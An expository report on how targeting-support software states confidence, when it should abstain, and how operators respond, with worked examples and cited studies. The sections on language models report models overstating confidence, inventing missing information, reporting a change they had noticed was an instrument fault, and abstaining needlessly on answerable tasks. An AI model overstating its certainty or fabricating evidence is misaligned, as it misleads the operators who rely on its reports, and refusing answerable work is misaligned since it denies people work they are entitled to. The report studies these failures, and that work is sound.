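To check whether scores match reality, developers sort test cases into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share of correct answers. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over groups of (cases in group / all cases) × |share correct − average score|.

Suppose a model labels 1,000 buildings as follows.

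| Average score | Buildings | Correct labels | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 200 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. On average, the scores are off by six percentage points.

This single figure does not show that the scores are too high in the first two groups and too low in the last, or whether mistakes are concentrated in one kind of terrain. If 300 of the 500 buildings in the top group stand in the desert and the model labelled all of them correctly, it labelled only 150 of the other 200 correctly. An operator in the woods then sees a score of 0.95 when only 75 per cent of the labels there are right. The figure also depends on where developers set the boundaries between groups, which is one reason why ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*,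 prefer the Brier score. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better: a wrong answer at 0.9 scores 0.81, and a correct one scores 0.01. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

A system can be well calibrated and still fail to identify combatants. If 3 per cent of a population are combatants, software that gives every person a score of 0.03 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its scores do not distinguish combatants from anyone else.

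### Base rates, and what "90 per cent accurate" means

A base rate is how common something, such as combatants or depots, is in the population the software examines. Suppose software screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 3 per cent, or 30,000, are combatants. It flags 90 per cent of the combatants (its sensitivity) and does not flag 90 per cent of the civilians (its specificity). It therefore flags 27,000 combatants and 97,000 of the 970,000 civilians. Only about 22 per cent of the 124,000 people flagged are combatants, a share called the positive predictive value.

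A contractor could truthfully call this software "90 per cent accurate" in three different ways, none of which describes the list of flagged people.

| Share | In this example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants whom the software flags | 27,000 of 30,000 | 90% |
| Civilians whom it leaves alone | 873,000 of 970,000 | 90% |
| All people whom it sorts correctly | 900,000 of 1,000,000 | 90% |
| Flagged people who are combatants | 27,000 of 124,000 | 22% |
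| Unflagged people who are civilians | 873,000 of 876,000 | 99.7% |

Software that flagged nobody would sort 97 per cent of people correctly. The term "false positive rate" can also mislead. Wolf uses it in one passage for the share of non-targets that a method classifies as targets (10 per cent here) and in another for the share of proposed targets that are mistakes (78 per cent). The error rate that journalists have reported for Lavender is also hard to interpret unless we know what it is a share of.

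Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, works out how strong a classifier has to be when the base rate is low. His subject is American software that predicts violent re-arrest before trial, but the arithmetic is the same. The likelihood ratio (LR) is the sensitivity divided by the share of negatives that the software flags, in this case 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. For a base rate π, the positive predictive value is

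PPV = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (1 / LR)).

At a base rate of 3 per cent, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time and about 291 to be right 90 per cent of the time. To reach 90 per cent with the same sensitivity, the software in the example would have to flag no more than 3,000 civilians, instead of 97,000.

Recalibration cannot close this gap. It could correct a misleading 0.9 beside each flagged name to 0.22, but it would not change how people are ranked. Pollanen also shows, in a simplified model, that heavier surveillance makes flags less reliable, because people who are watched more closely accumulate more recorded "risk factors" even if they do nothing wrong. In a war, civilians in a closely monitored district might have more recorded contacts with suspects. If the software flagged 20 per cent of those civilians instead of 10, the positive predictive value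 would drop from 22 to 12 per cent at the same base rate.

The result depends on whom the software screens, so the example does not apply to every targeting system. In a garrison town where 60 per cent of the people screened are combatants, the same classifier's flags would be right 93 per cent of the time. A second check could also improve accuracy. If analysts tested the 124,000 flagged people with an independent method of equal strength, about 34,000 would remain, of whom 71 per cent would be combatants. But a check that used the same telephone data could repeat the same mistakes and improve the list very little.

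### How calibration breaks in war

Published accuracy figures for Maven vary widely. Ogîgău-Neamțiu gives over 90 per cent for detecting objects in drone video under good conditions. A 2026 article in Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, that put Maven's accuracy at roughly 60 per cent overall, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In the same data, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. These accounts don't define success precisely, and the software may have improved since, but they agree that accuracy depends heavily on the setting.

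Confidence scores may not fall when accuracy does, and the loss of accuracy then does more harm. In Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021), Major General Daniel Simpson of the U.S. Air Force described a test of experimental target-recognition software. Developers first gave it data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then switched to one that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The software was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but reported 90 per cent confidence. This is one official's recollection of one test, without a published sample size, but it shows why temperature scaling on old data is not enough, because a temperature that suits the oblique view can be useless for the vertical one.

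An enemy can also deliberately change the conditions in which a targeting system operates. Ogîgău-Neamțiu argues that adversaries break patterns once they realise that someone is tracking them, which undermines the assumption that future data will resemble training data. Suppose 100 objects score 0.95 and 95 of them are real missile launchers, and the enemy then adds 100 decoys that get the same score. Only 95 of the 200 objects are now real, or just under 48 per cent, although the software is the same. Camouflage causes the opposite error, in which the system misses real targets. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, told Military Times, in the article carried by Air Force Times, that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged.

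Developers could correct the scores if they learned quickly which nominations were wrong. In war they often can't, because the enemy holds the ground, the strike has destroyed the evidence or nobody goes to look. Small samples also give imprecise estimates. If investigators confirm that 18 of 20 nominations were correct, the observed rate is 90 per cent, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 70 to 97 per cent. To narrow the margin to three points either way, they would have to check nearly 400 nominations chosen at random, but they are more likely to look into strikes that drew complaints or that someone filmed.

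Past strikes can also be a poor source of training labels because a model trained on analysts' past nominations learns to reproduce the analysts' judgements, including their mistakes. Suppose developers label everyone the analysts nominated as a combatant, but only 80 of every 100 were. A model that reproduced the labels perfectly would score 100 per cent and show excellent calibration when tested against them, yet one in five of the people it flagged would not be combatants. Counting everyone killed in a strike as a combatant unless someone proves otherwise would hide the error further.

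*The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), on the International Committee of the Red Cross blog, gives two examples of what a model might learn from such data. If fighters unlawfully use one ambulance, the system may learn to treat all ambulances as legitimate targets, and if the data carry a gender bias, it may learn to treat all civilian men as combatants. A calibration test may not reveal either error, because the test labels can contain the same bias.

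### The confidence that language models state

A language model can write "90 per cent confident" beneath its summary of the evidence on a building, but this is a different kind of number from a classifier's score. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) describes it as more generated text, because training teaches a model to imitate how people state their confidence but does not teach it how often such statements are correct. Several recent studies have tested whether these numbers are useful anyway.

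*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on science, logic, reading and other subjects. The models stated an average confidence of 88 per cent and were right 79 per cent of the time. In one test, they guessed a person's age at death from the person's sex and current age, and estimated the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. American life tables supplied the true probabilities. For a margin of one year, the models' average estimate was 34.2 per cent, but the true figure was 9.6 per cent. For a margin of 20 years, their average estimate was 80.5 per cent and the true figure was 92.0 per cent.

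Confidence changed less than accuracy did, and it was most inflated on the hardest questions. This is a problem for targeting, because operators most need a warning when the evidence is thin. On the life-table test, models built to reason step by step did much better, with an expected calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150 for ordinary chat models. The chat models chose a multiple of five for 91 per cent of their estimates, much as people do.

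ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models, most of them newer, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were impossible to answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A respondent who guesses among four options and always states 25 per cent gets an expected Brier score of 0.1875. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, slightly better than the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was among Google's newest, so a force cannot assume that an update will improve calibration.

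The confidence that small models state may be especially unreliable. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence in more than 90 per cent of cases when asked simply for a percentage, whether they are right or not. Units without a reliable connection to a data centre might have to use models of about this size.

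Poorly calibrated scores can still rank cases usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50 per cent chance of settling, and forecast its success on each. After excluding 13, they asked it to settle the other 87. A randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. An analyst could use such forecasts to decide which summaries to check first, but not as probabilities.

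None of these studies used intelligence reports or targets, so they do not provide a correction that a force could apply to Maven's summaries. Developing one would require testing on reports already known to be true or false.

### Whether to give a number at all

Some critics think that much of this uncertainty should not be expressed in numbers. *Warification and the Illusion of Precision*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, argues that the judgment behind an attack depends on context and cannot be quantified, and that algorithms do not make this apparent to their users. For example, a building may house both civilians and suspected militants, and a score for "militant activity" does not weigh one group against the other. There is also no legal figure to compare the score with, because humanitarian law sets no numerical threshold for acceptable civilian casualties, as the Arab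 Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* notes. Ogîgău-Neamțiu distinguishes risk, where past data allow a reasonable estimate of the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. A score of 0.87 for the enemy's intentions presents uncertainty as risk, because it implies an estimate that past data cannot support.

Wolf, by contrast, considers it a precaution in its own right to measure how often a method proposes civilians as targets. Without that rate, a commander cannot judge whether the method is lawful or whether a further check is worth the delay. A check that halves the mistakes would prevent 100 if 200 of 1,000 nominations were wrong, but only 5 if 10 were wrong. Pollanen likewise wants risk reports to state their uncertainty in plain language. A screen that reads "ammunition depot" looks more certain than one that reads "ammunition depot, 0.72", even when the underlying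 doubt is the same.

Wolf's case is convincing for anything that someone can count, such as image labels, outdated records or flagged people who turn out to be civilians. It does not justify a probability of lawfulness, which would have no count behind it. The depot's entry could instead read: "Storage building: 0.9 on desert test images, not tested in woodland. Ammunition inside: one photograph from 2018 and one informant from 2025, no measured probability." This keeps the measured figure for the building separate from the evidence about its contents. It takes longer to read than "0.9", and whether it leads to better decisions has to be tested on operators.

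## When the system should decline to recommend

Given a score of 0.9 for the hypothetical depot, the software could nominate the building, drop it, or abstain and refer the case to a person or to further collection. The best choice depends on how likely the nomination is to be valid and how serious each kind of mistake would be, so the score alone is not enough to decide.

### The reject-option rule

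Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a classifier that may refuse some cases. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* sets out the form of this rule that assigns a loss to abstaining. The classifier abstains whenever the expected loss from deciding, which is the loss from a mistake multiplied by its probability, is greater than the loss from abstaining.

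Let p be the probability that a nomination is valid. Suppose a referral has a loss of 1, a wrong nomination 100 and a missed valid target 10. The units are arbitrary because only the ratios matter.

| Action | Cost if the target is valid | Cost if it is not | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominate | 0 | 100 | 100(1 − p) |
| Drop | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Refer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nominating has a lower expected loss than referring when 100(1 − p) < 1, so the software should nominate when p > 0.99. Dropping has a lower expected loss than referring when 10p < 1, so the software should drop when p < 0.10. It should refer everything in between.

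For the depot at 0.9, the expected loss is 10 for nominating, 9 for dropping and 1 for referring. The score is therefore well inside the range for referral, although many operators would read it as near certainty. If nobody were available to take the case, the software should drop the building, because 0.9 is just below the break-even point of 0.909 between nominating and dropping.

The rule treats p as the true probability, so it needs well-calibrated scores. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. To confirm that a threshold of 0.99 works as intended, investigators would have to check about 300 nominations above it and find every one correct. They could then be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 are wrong.

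The table also assumes that the reviewer always gets a referred case right. If reviewers instead approve 5 per cent of invalid targets and reject 5 per cent of valid ones, a referral has an expected loss of 1 + 5(1 − p) + 0.5p. The nomination threshold hardly changes, from 0.99 to 0.984, but the software should now drop everything below 0.41 instead of 0.10, because most of the weaker nominations are invalid and a fallible reviewer may approve them.

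A person has to set the costs, because they can't be derived from data. Someone has to decide that nominating a clinic is 100 times as bad as taking up an analyst's time. If that person chose 1,000 instead, the nomination threshold would be 0.999. Software with a fixed threshold implies such a choice even if nobody wrote it down. A system that nominates everything above 0.8 and refers the cases just below treats a wrong nomination as only five times as bad as a referral.

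### Coverage and error

Coverage is the share of cases on which the system gives an answer. Suppose well-calibrated software scores 1,000 buildings by the probability that each is a valid target: 200 at 0.995, 300 at 0.95, 200 at 0.80, 100 at 0.50 and 200 at 0.05. It drops the last group, which contains 10 valid targets. How many of the other 800 buildings it nominates depends on the threshold the force sets.

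| Nominate above | Nominations | Wrong nominations | Referrals | Coverage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 1 | 600 | 40% | 800 |
| 0.90 | 500 | 16 | 300 | 70% | 2,000 |
| 0.75 | 700 | 56 | 100 | 90% | 5,800 |

Raising coverage from 40 to 90 per cent avoids 500 referrals but adds 55 wrong nominations. Referring all 1,000 buildings would incur a total penalty of 1,000, and even the best setting reduces that by only a fifth. When mistakes carry a high penalty, software of this quality has to refer most buildings to people.

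Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the share of rejected cases changes with the threshold. A force could in principle estimate its mistakes this way without investigating any strike, but the estimate would be only as accurate as the system's probabilities.

Machine-learning researchers call this approach selective prediction. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built a version with a cap on referrals. Their software looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti and referred a photograph to a person if its score fell between two thresholds. They chose the thresholds that gave the highest combined accuracy of software and people within the cap. They estimated that referring 1 per cent of photographs would reduce people's work from 302 hours a month to about 3. The referred photographs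 were harder for the software, which would have been right about only 57.7 per cent of them, compared with about 97.8 per cent of those it kept.

### Learning to defer

A low score is a good reason for referral only if the reviewer is likely to do better. Systems that learn to defer estimate whether that is so for each case. Suppose the software has a 70 per cent chance of labelling a building in woodland correctly and an analyst who knows the region has a 90 per cent chance, so the case should go to her. If cloud covers half of another building, the software might have a 60 per cent chance and the analyst 55. Referring that picture to her would not improve the odds of a correct label, and the force should wait for a radar image instead.

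Mozannar and Sontag tested a method of this kind in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). Their classifier correctly labelled 79 per cent of the images in a standard set with 100 categories. A simulated expert was right 94 per cent of the time in some categories and guessed in the others. When the expert knew between 30 and 90 of the categories, the method was on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than a rule based only on the classifier's confidence. Outside that range, the two were about equally accurate.

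This is a modest gain under favourable conditions, since real analysts' skill does not divide so neatly. To estimate each analyst's skill, a force would need many of their past judgments on cases where the truth later became known, and such cases are scarce in war. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that also chooses what information the expert should receive, taking into account the cost of obtaining it. For the depot, this would mean deciding which analyst to ask and whether to order another drone flight first.

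### Triggers that need no probability

Software that abstains only when its score is low will miss some cases where it should abstain. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for cases that could belong to more than one class, from novelty rejection, for cases unlike the training data. The score may still be high on a novel case. Simple checks can detect several other reasons to abstain that are unrelated to the model's score.

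| Trigger | What the software checks | Where the case could go |
|---|---|---|
| Expired record | Whether the evidence is older than the limit for this kind of fact | New collection |
| Conflicting sources | Whether two sources give incompatible answers to the same question | An analyst with access to both |
| Missing provenance | Whether each claim has a link to its original source | The office that made the entry |
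| Unfamiliar input | Whether the terrain, sensor and viewing angle are among those tested | An analyst who knows the terrain or sensor |
| Protected site nearby | Whether a hospital, school or similar site lies within a set distance | A legal adviser and whoever estimates civilian harm |

A check on the viewing angle could have made the U.S. Air Force's overconfident target-recognition software abstain. Disagreement among the models in an ensemble can also reveal unfamiliar input. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes El-Yaniv and Wiener's strict version of this test, in which the system answers only if all the classifiers consistent with the training data agree.

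Running these checks outside the model that makes the recommendation is safer, because a model can report a conflict and still give an answer that doesn't account for it. In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 12 AI agents decades of raw satellite data and asked how the land at 56 sites had changed. For 22 of the questions, they altered the data from one satellite, usually by scaling its values from 2018 onward, although nothing on the ground had changed. Comparing the data with that from another satellite operating at the same time would have exposed every alteration. Yet 53.5 per cent of the answers that had been right in all three runs on the original data were wrong on the altered data.

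In one run, an agent noted that the altered satellite's data diverged from that of its twin, which showed no significant decline in vegetation, but still reported a decline. Agents attributed the apparent change to the instrument in only 3.5 per cent of the failed runs. The questions concerned forests, lakes and snow, but an instrument problem could also make activity at a depot appear to change. A fixed rule can refer the case for review whenever two satellites disagree by more than a set amount, without relying on the agent's interpretation.

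If five independent triggers for abstention each apply to 10 per cent of cases, 41 per cent of cases will have at least one. The checks also rely on the same databases whose errors they are supposed to catch, so a search for protected sites will miss a school that nobody has entered in the database.

### Forms of abstention

| Form | What the operator sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | No mark on the building | It looks the same as a building that the software checked and found harmless |
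| "Unknown" label | A mark for an unresolved case, ideally with the reason | The operator may fill the gap with a guess |
| Warning that can be bypassed | The recommendation with a warning beside it | Dismissing it can become a habit |
| Block | No way to approve until a named authority lifts it | It causes delay, and the authority may lift it without looking |

Showing nothing when the system abstains is hard to justify, because an "unknown" label takes up little more than screen space. The label is more useful with a reason. *EARS* (2026) applies this idea to systems made up of several AI models. When a specialised model abstains, it also gives a reason, which the other parts of the system use to coordinate what happens next. In a targeting system, "cloud over the roof" could prompt a request for radar, and "the two reports disagree" could send the case to an analyst.

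A warning is a weak form of abstention if the operator can bypass it and still approve the recommendation. Such a warning suits minor doubts or cases where waiting is dangerous. It is a poor safeguard against expired records if commanders can dismiss it to save time, as they reportedly did before the strike on the school in Minab.

A block that can only be overridden with an officer's signature makes someone answerable for going ahead, which is a good reason to use it for protected sites and for records with no usable history. Blocks have to be rare, because if 40 per cent of nominations need the same colonel's signature, he will probably start signing without reading, and the block will then add delay but little more protection than a warning.

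### How people respond when the software abstains

Developers often estimate the benefit of selective prediction by combining the software's answers on the cases it keeps with people's earlier answers on the cases it refers to them. This assumes that people decide referred cases as they would without the software.

Bondi and colleagues tested the assumption with 198 people recruited online. Each person judged whether an animal was present in each of 80 photographs that the software had referred to humans. The photographs came with no message, a statement that the software had deferred, the software's guess, or both the statement and the guess. By design, the software's guess was right for exactly half of the photographs.

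People were right 58.4 per cent of the time with no message and 61.9 per cent when they were told only that the software had deferred. The researchers think people may have taken the message as a sign of a hard case and concentrated more. Showing the software's guess reduced accuracy. On photographs that the software had got wrong, people who saw only its guess were right 41.9 per cent of the time, against 50.6 per cent in the other conditions.

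Compared with no message, a wrong guess lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 points, while a correct guess raised it by only 5.1. Correct guesses helped less because people and software tended to find the same photographs difficult, so a correct guess mostly confirmed what people already thought. A targeting system that abstains should therefore probably not add a guess, as in "unknown, but probably a depot". Bondi and colleagues do not expect the exact pattern to hold for other data, uses or levels of expertise.

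Results from medicine are less encouraging. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions. The software made separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, since a patient could have any combination of the three or none. The table covers the diagnoses that the software got wrong and, in a small share of cases, those for which the researchers withheld a correct prediction to imitate an imperfect system.

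| Condition | Correct treatment decisions | Unnecessary treatments | Missed treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Software shows its prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Software abstains | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Abstention removed the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the message "the model defers to you" to mean that the patient did not have the disease, or the predictions they could still see for the other diseases may have drawn their attention. The estimates have wide margins of error, and clinicians always saw the cases without software first, which may have affected the results.

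The danger of mistaking an abstention for a negative result depends on what the software is looking for. If it marks threats and abstains on a building, an operator who concludes that there is no threat may leave a missile launcher alone. If it marks clinics and schools, an operator who concludes that the building is neither could approve a strike on a clinic.

The usual remedy is to label abstentions clearly and train people to understand them. Jabbour and colleagues did much of this. Before seeing any abstentions, clinicians had to confirm that the software "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but they still missed more treatments. Practice may help, since missed treatments rose by only 2 points among clinicians who had used such tools before, against 13 among the rest. But the experienced group was small and also differed in age and profession. A stronger safeguard,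 which the study did not test, would be for the system to block approval of the target until a person has recorded an answer to the open question and the evidence for it.

Abstention can also change how people treat the advice they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance. For one group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of them. Both groups then received the same kind of advice on the last two. People who rated their own financial skill highly accepted that advice 53.3 per cent of the time if the AI had abstained earlier and 38.2 per cent if it had not. Among the others, the rates were 68.1 and 73.4 per cent, a difference that may be due to chance.

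Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the increase to a lighter mental burden, since confident people had fewer recommendations to reconcile with their own views. But the comparison group also received two recommendations to switch to an equally good option, which may have irritated people who already had a good answer. The advice in the experiment was always sound, so accepting more of it was an improvement. If a targeting system withheld some recommendations but the rest were often wrong, the same increase in trust would do harm.

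### Whether language models decline when they should

A language model that summarises the reports on the depot should sometimes answer that the reports do not establish what is inside. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions lacked a necessary detail, some rested on a false premise, and others concerned events after the model's training. Larger models did barely better than small ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced correct abstentions by 24 per cent on average, and the decline appeared even in mathematics and science.

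The reasoning models' working often contained signs of doubt, but the models then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) and *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) report the same failure to abstain after detecting a problem. Software could search the working for signs of doubt, but when Kirichenko and colleagues counted these as abstentions, a larger share of the abstentions was unnecessary. Instructions describing when to abstain helped without this drawback, but not enough to make the models reliable.

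Those models are old, but later ones have similar problems. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six vision-language models on 6,069 robot instructions, each paired with a picture. The models abstained 41.3 per cent of the time when the object in the instruction was missing from the picture, but only 2.6 per cent of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object. An order to inspect "the building by the road" is dangerous in the same way if there are three such buildings. In the model family where the researchers varied reasoning effort, more of it again made abstention rarer.

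Some of the newest models abstain often, but not always on the right questions. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. They asked each question twice, once with the correct answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place, and the models could always abstain.

| Model | Abstentions with the correct answer present | Abstentions with it removed |
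|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Across all eight models, removing the correct answer increased abstention by only about 5 percentage points. Most of the abstentions that make Astra seem cautious had little to do with whether a correct answer was available. Some of them may still be reasonable, since a model that does not know the answer has reason to abstain either way. The questions also came from an automated process, and no Arctic scientist checked them.

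On the satellite questions, Zhang and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 agents declined in at least 30 of 36 runs when there were too few clear images to answer. Gemini 3 Flash declined in only 5. But three of OpenAI's models also declined in 46 to 67 per cent of runs on a group of answerable questions about mapping changes from the images, mostly without opening an image. When they answered, they were right at least 85 per cent of the time. In a targeting system, such a model would label much of its own work "insufficient evidence" and pass it to analysts. A force therefore has to test for unnecessary abstentions as well as for answers the evidence does not support.

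Developers can also tell a model how much an abstention is worth. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model to respond to a sentence stating this value. The idea is close to Chow's rule. If a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer nothing and an abstention 0.8, the model should answer only when it is more than 80 per cent sure. The trained model also abstains on questions that have an answer but are too hard for it. This is the right behaviour for an operator, provided the model accurately estimates its chance of being correct.

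### Speed, workload and deliberate provocation

Speed is one of the main reasons for using the software, and every referral takes time. The delay usually matters little for a fixed depot, but if the target may escape, the penalty for referral should include its possible loss. With a 30 per cent chance of losing a valid target worth 10, the penalty is 1 + 3p, where p is the probability that the target is valid, and the nomination threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.96. The effect is small because the penalty for a wrong nomination is still 100.

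The objection is much stronger if the target is about to kill people. If missing a launcher that is ready to fire carries a penalty of 1,000, a referral with the same chance of loss has an expected penalty of 1 + 300p, and the rule recommends nominating any target whose probability p of being correctly identified is above about 0.25. Near that threshold, about three in four nominations would be wrong. This result depends on the chosen penalties, but it also shows why such a rule cannot be used without the separate legal duty to cancel or refrain from an attack in cases of doubt.

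Too many referrals can also overwhelm reviewers. At 10 minutes each, the 600 referrals in the earlier example would take 100 hours, or two and a half days for five reviewers working eight-hour shifts. As *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) notes, a workload that is manageable over a month may still be impossible on a particular day, so the limits have to apply to each day or shift. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) also accounts for changes in reviewers' accuracy as their work accumulates. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most methods still learn from past records, but a new team's abilities may only become clear on the job.

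The system's behavior once reviewers are fully occupied matters more than how it distributes the cases. A designer might raise the penalty for a referral from 1 to 6 to reflect the reviewers' scarcer time. The rule would then nominate everything above 0.94, including the 300 buildings at 0.95 in the earlier example, 15 of which are not valid targets. These would go forward without a referral, so the system would accept weaker evidence when people had the least time to check it. A safer design keeps the nomination threshold fixed and lets the excess cases wait. The force then loses some valid targets, but a shortage of reviewers does not lead to more wrong nominations.

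An enemy who knows that the software abstains on strange or ambiguous objects can deliberately create such objects. Netting over a launcher may be enough to delay an attack, and 1,000 ambiguous decoys would occupy the same five reviewers for more than four days. But *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) argues that in many safety-critical uses, abstaining on a manipulated input is less harmful than giving a wrong answer. Without the option to abstain, the same decoys could lead to strikes on the wrong objects.

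Abstention still has drawbacks. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) points out that earlier research often ignored the harm of rejecting inputs with only small alterations. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that there is a trade-off between performance on ordinary inputs and resistance to manipulated ones, however the system chooses when to abstain. A force can limit the damage by monitoring the abstention rate. If the rate jumps from 10 to 60 per cent in one district, something there has changed, and a different type of sensor may reveal what.

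The hardest case is when an enemy paints a hospital's emblem on an ammunition depot. The check for protected sites will then delay the attack, as the enemy intends, until someone has investigated. Removing the check would defeat this trick, but it would also remove a safeguard from every real hospital.

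## Automation bias and time pressure in the laboratory

Most of the safeguards described so far, such as a date showing that a label is old, an "unknown" mark or a warning about a single source, work only if the operator looks at them before approving a nomination. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how often people overlook such signs when software advises them, often in simulated cockpits and control rooms.

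### How advice replaces a person's own check

Suppose the software labels a building a depot, although the drone video shows ambulances parked outside. If the operator approves the target, she makes a commission error by acting on wrong advice. Now suppose the building is a depot, but the software gives no alert about a clinic next door. If she doesn't notice the clinic either, she makes an omission error. An omission error is harder to notice than a commission error because it leaves no recommendation on the screen that someone could question.

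In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues study how people respond when software fails for the first time after a long run of correct advice. They connect automation bias with wrong advice and complacency with missing advice. Many other researchers use "automation bias" for the errors people make in either case.

Psychologists offer several explanations, which can all be true of the same operator. One is that a ready answer replaces her own search. She may never look at the video, or she may see the ambulances and give them too little weight because the software's label is "depot". A larger video image could help an operator who hasn't looked, but would do little for one who saw the ambulances and still accepted the label.

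Another explanation is that she shifts her attention to other tasks. She may have a radio, a second video feed and a queue of nominations to deal with, so it is sensible to watch less closely what the software already monitors, although this fails when the software misses something.

She may also feel that she shares responsibility with the software, as if it were a colleague whose job is to check. People do this with human colleagues too. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on five studies of the subject, cites an experiment in which people had to spot brief flashes on a computer screen. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

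If software is right more often than its operator and each check takes time, accepting most of its advice unchecked may be the best policy, even though some of that advice will be wrong. Researchers therefore can't infer automation bias from a single mistake. They have to show that the person had better evidence available or relied on the software more than its record justified.

### The flight-monitoring experiments

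The best-known experiment, reported in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), meets this condition. It compared people's errors in a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, split into two groups. The first study in Skitka's NASA report has the same size and design, and the report describes it in detail.

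Each student completed eight flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press the right button at each of 100 events, which occurred when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. For half of the students, a monitoring aid announced the events and told them what to press, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers told these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

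| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Does not apply |
| Total score out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Lack of time does not explain the difference, because both groups had the same ten seconds to respond before a gauge returned to normal. The aid's wrong instructions led to even more errors. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six of them, and only one followed none, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

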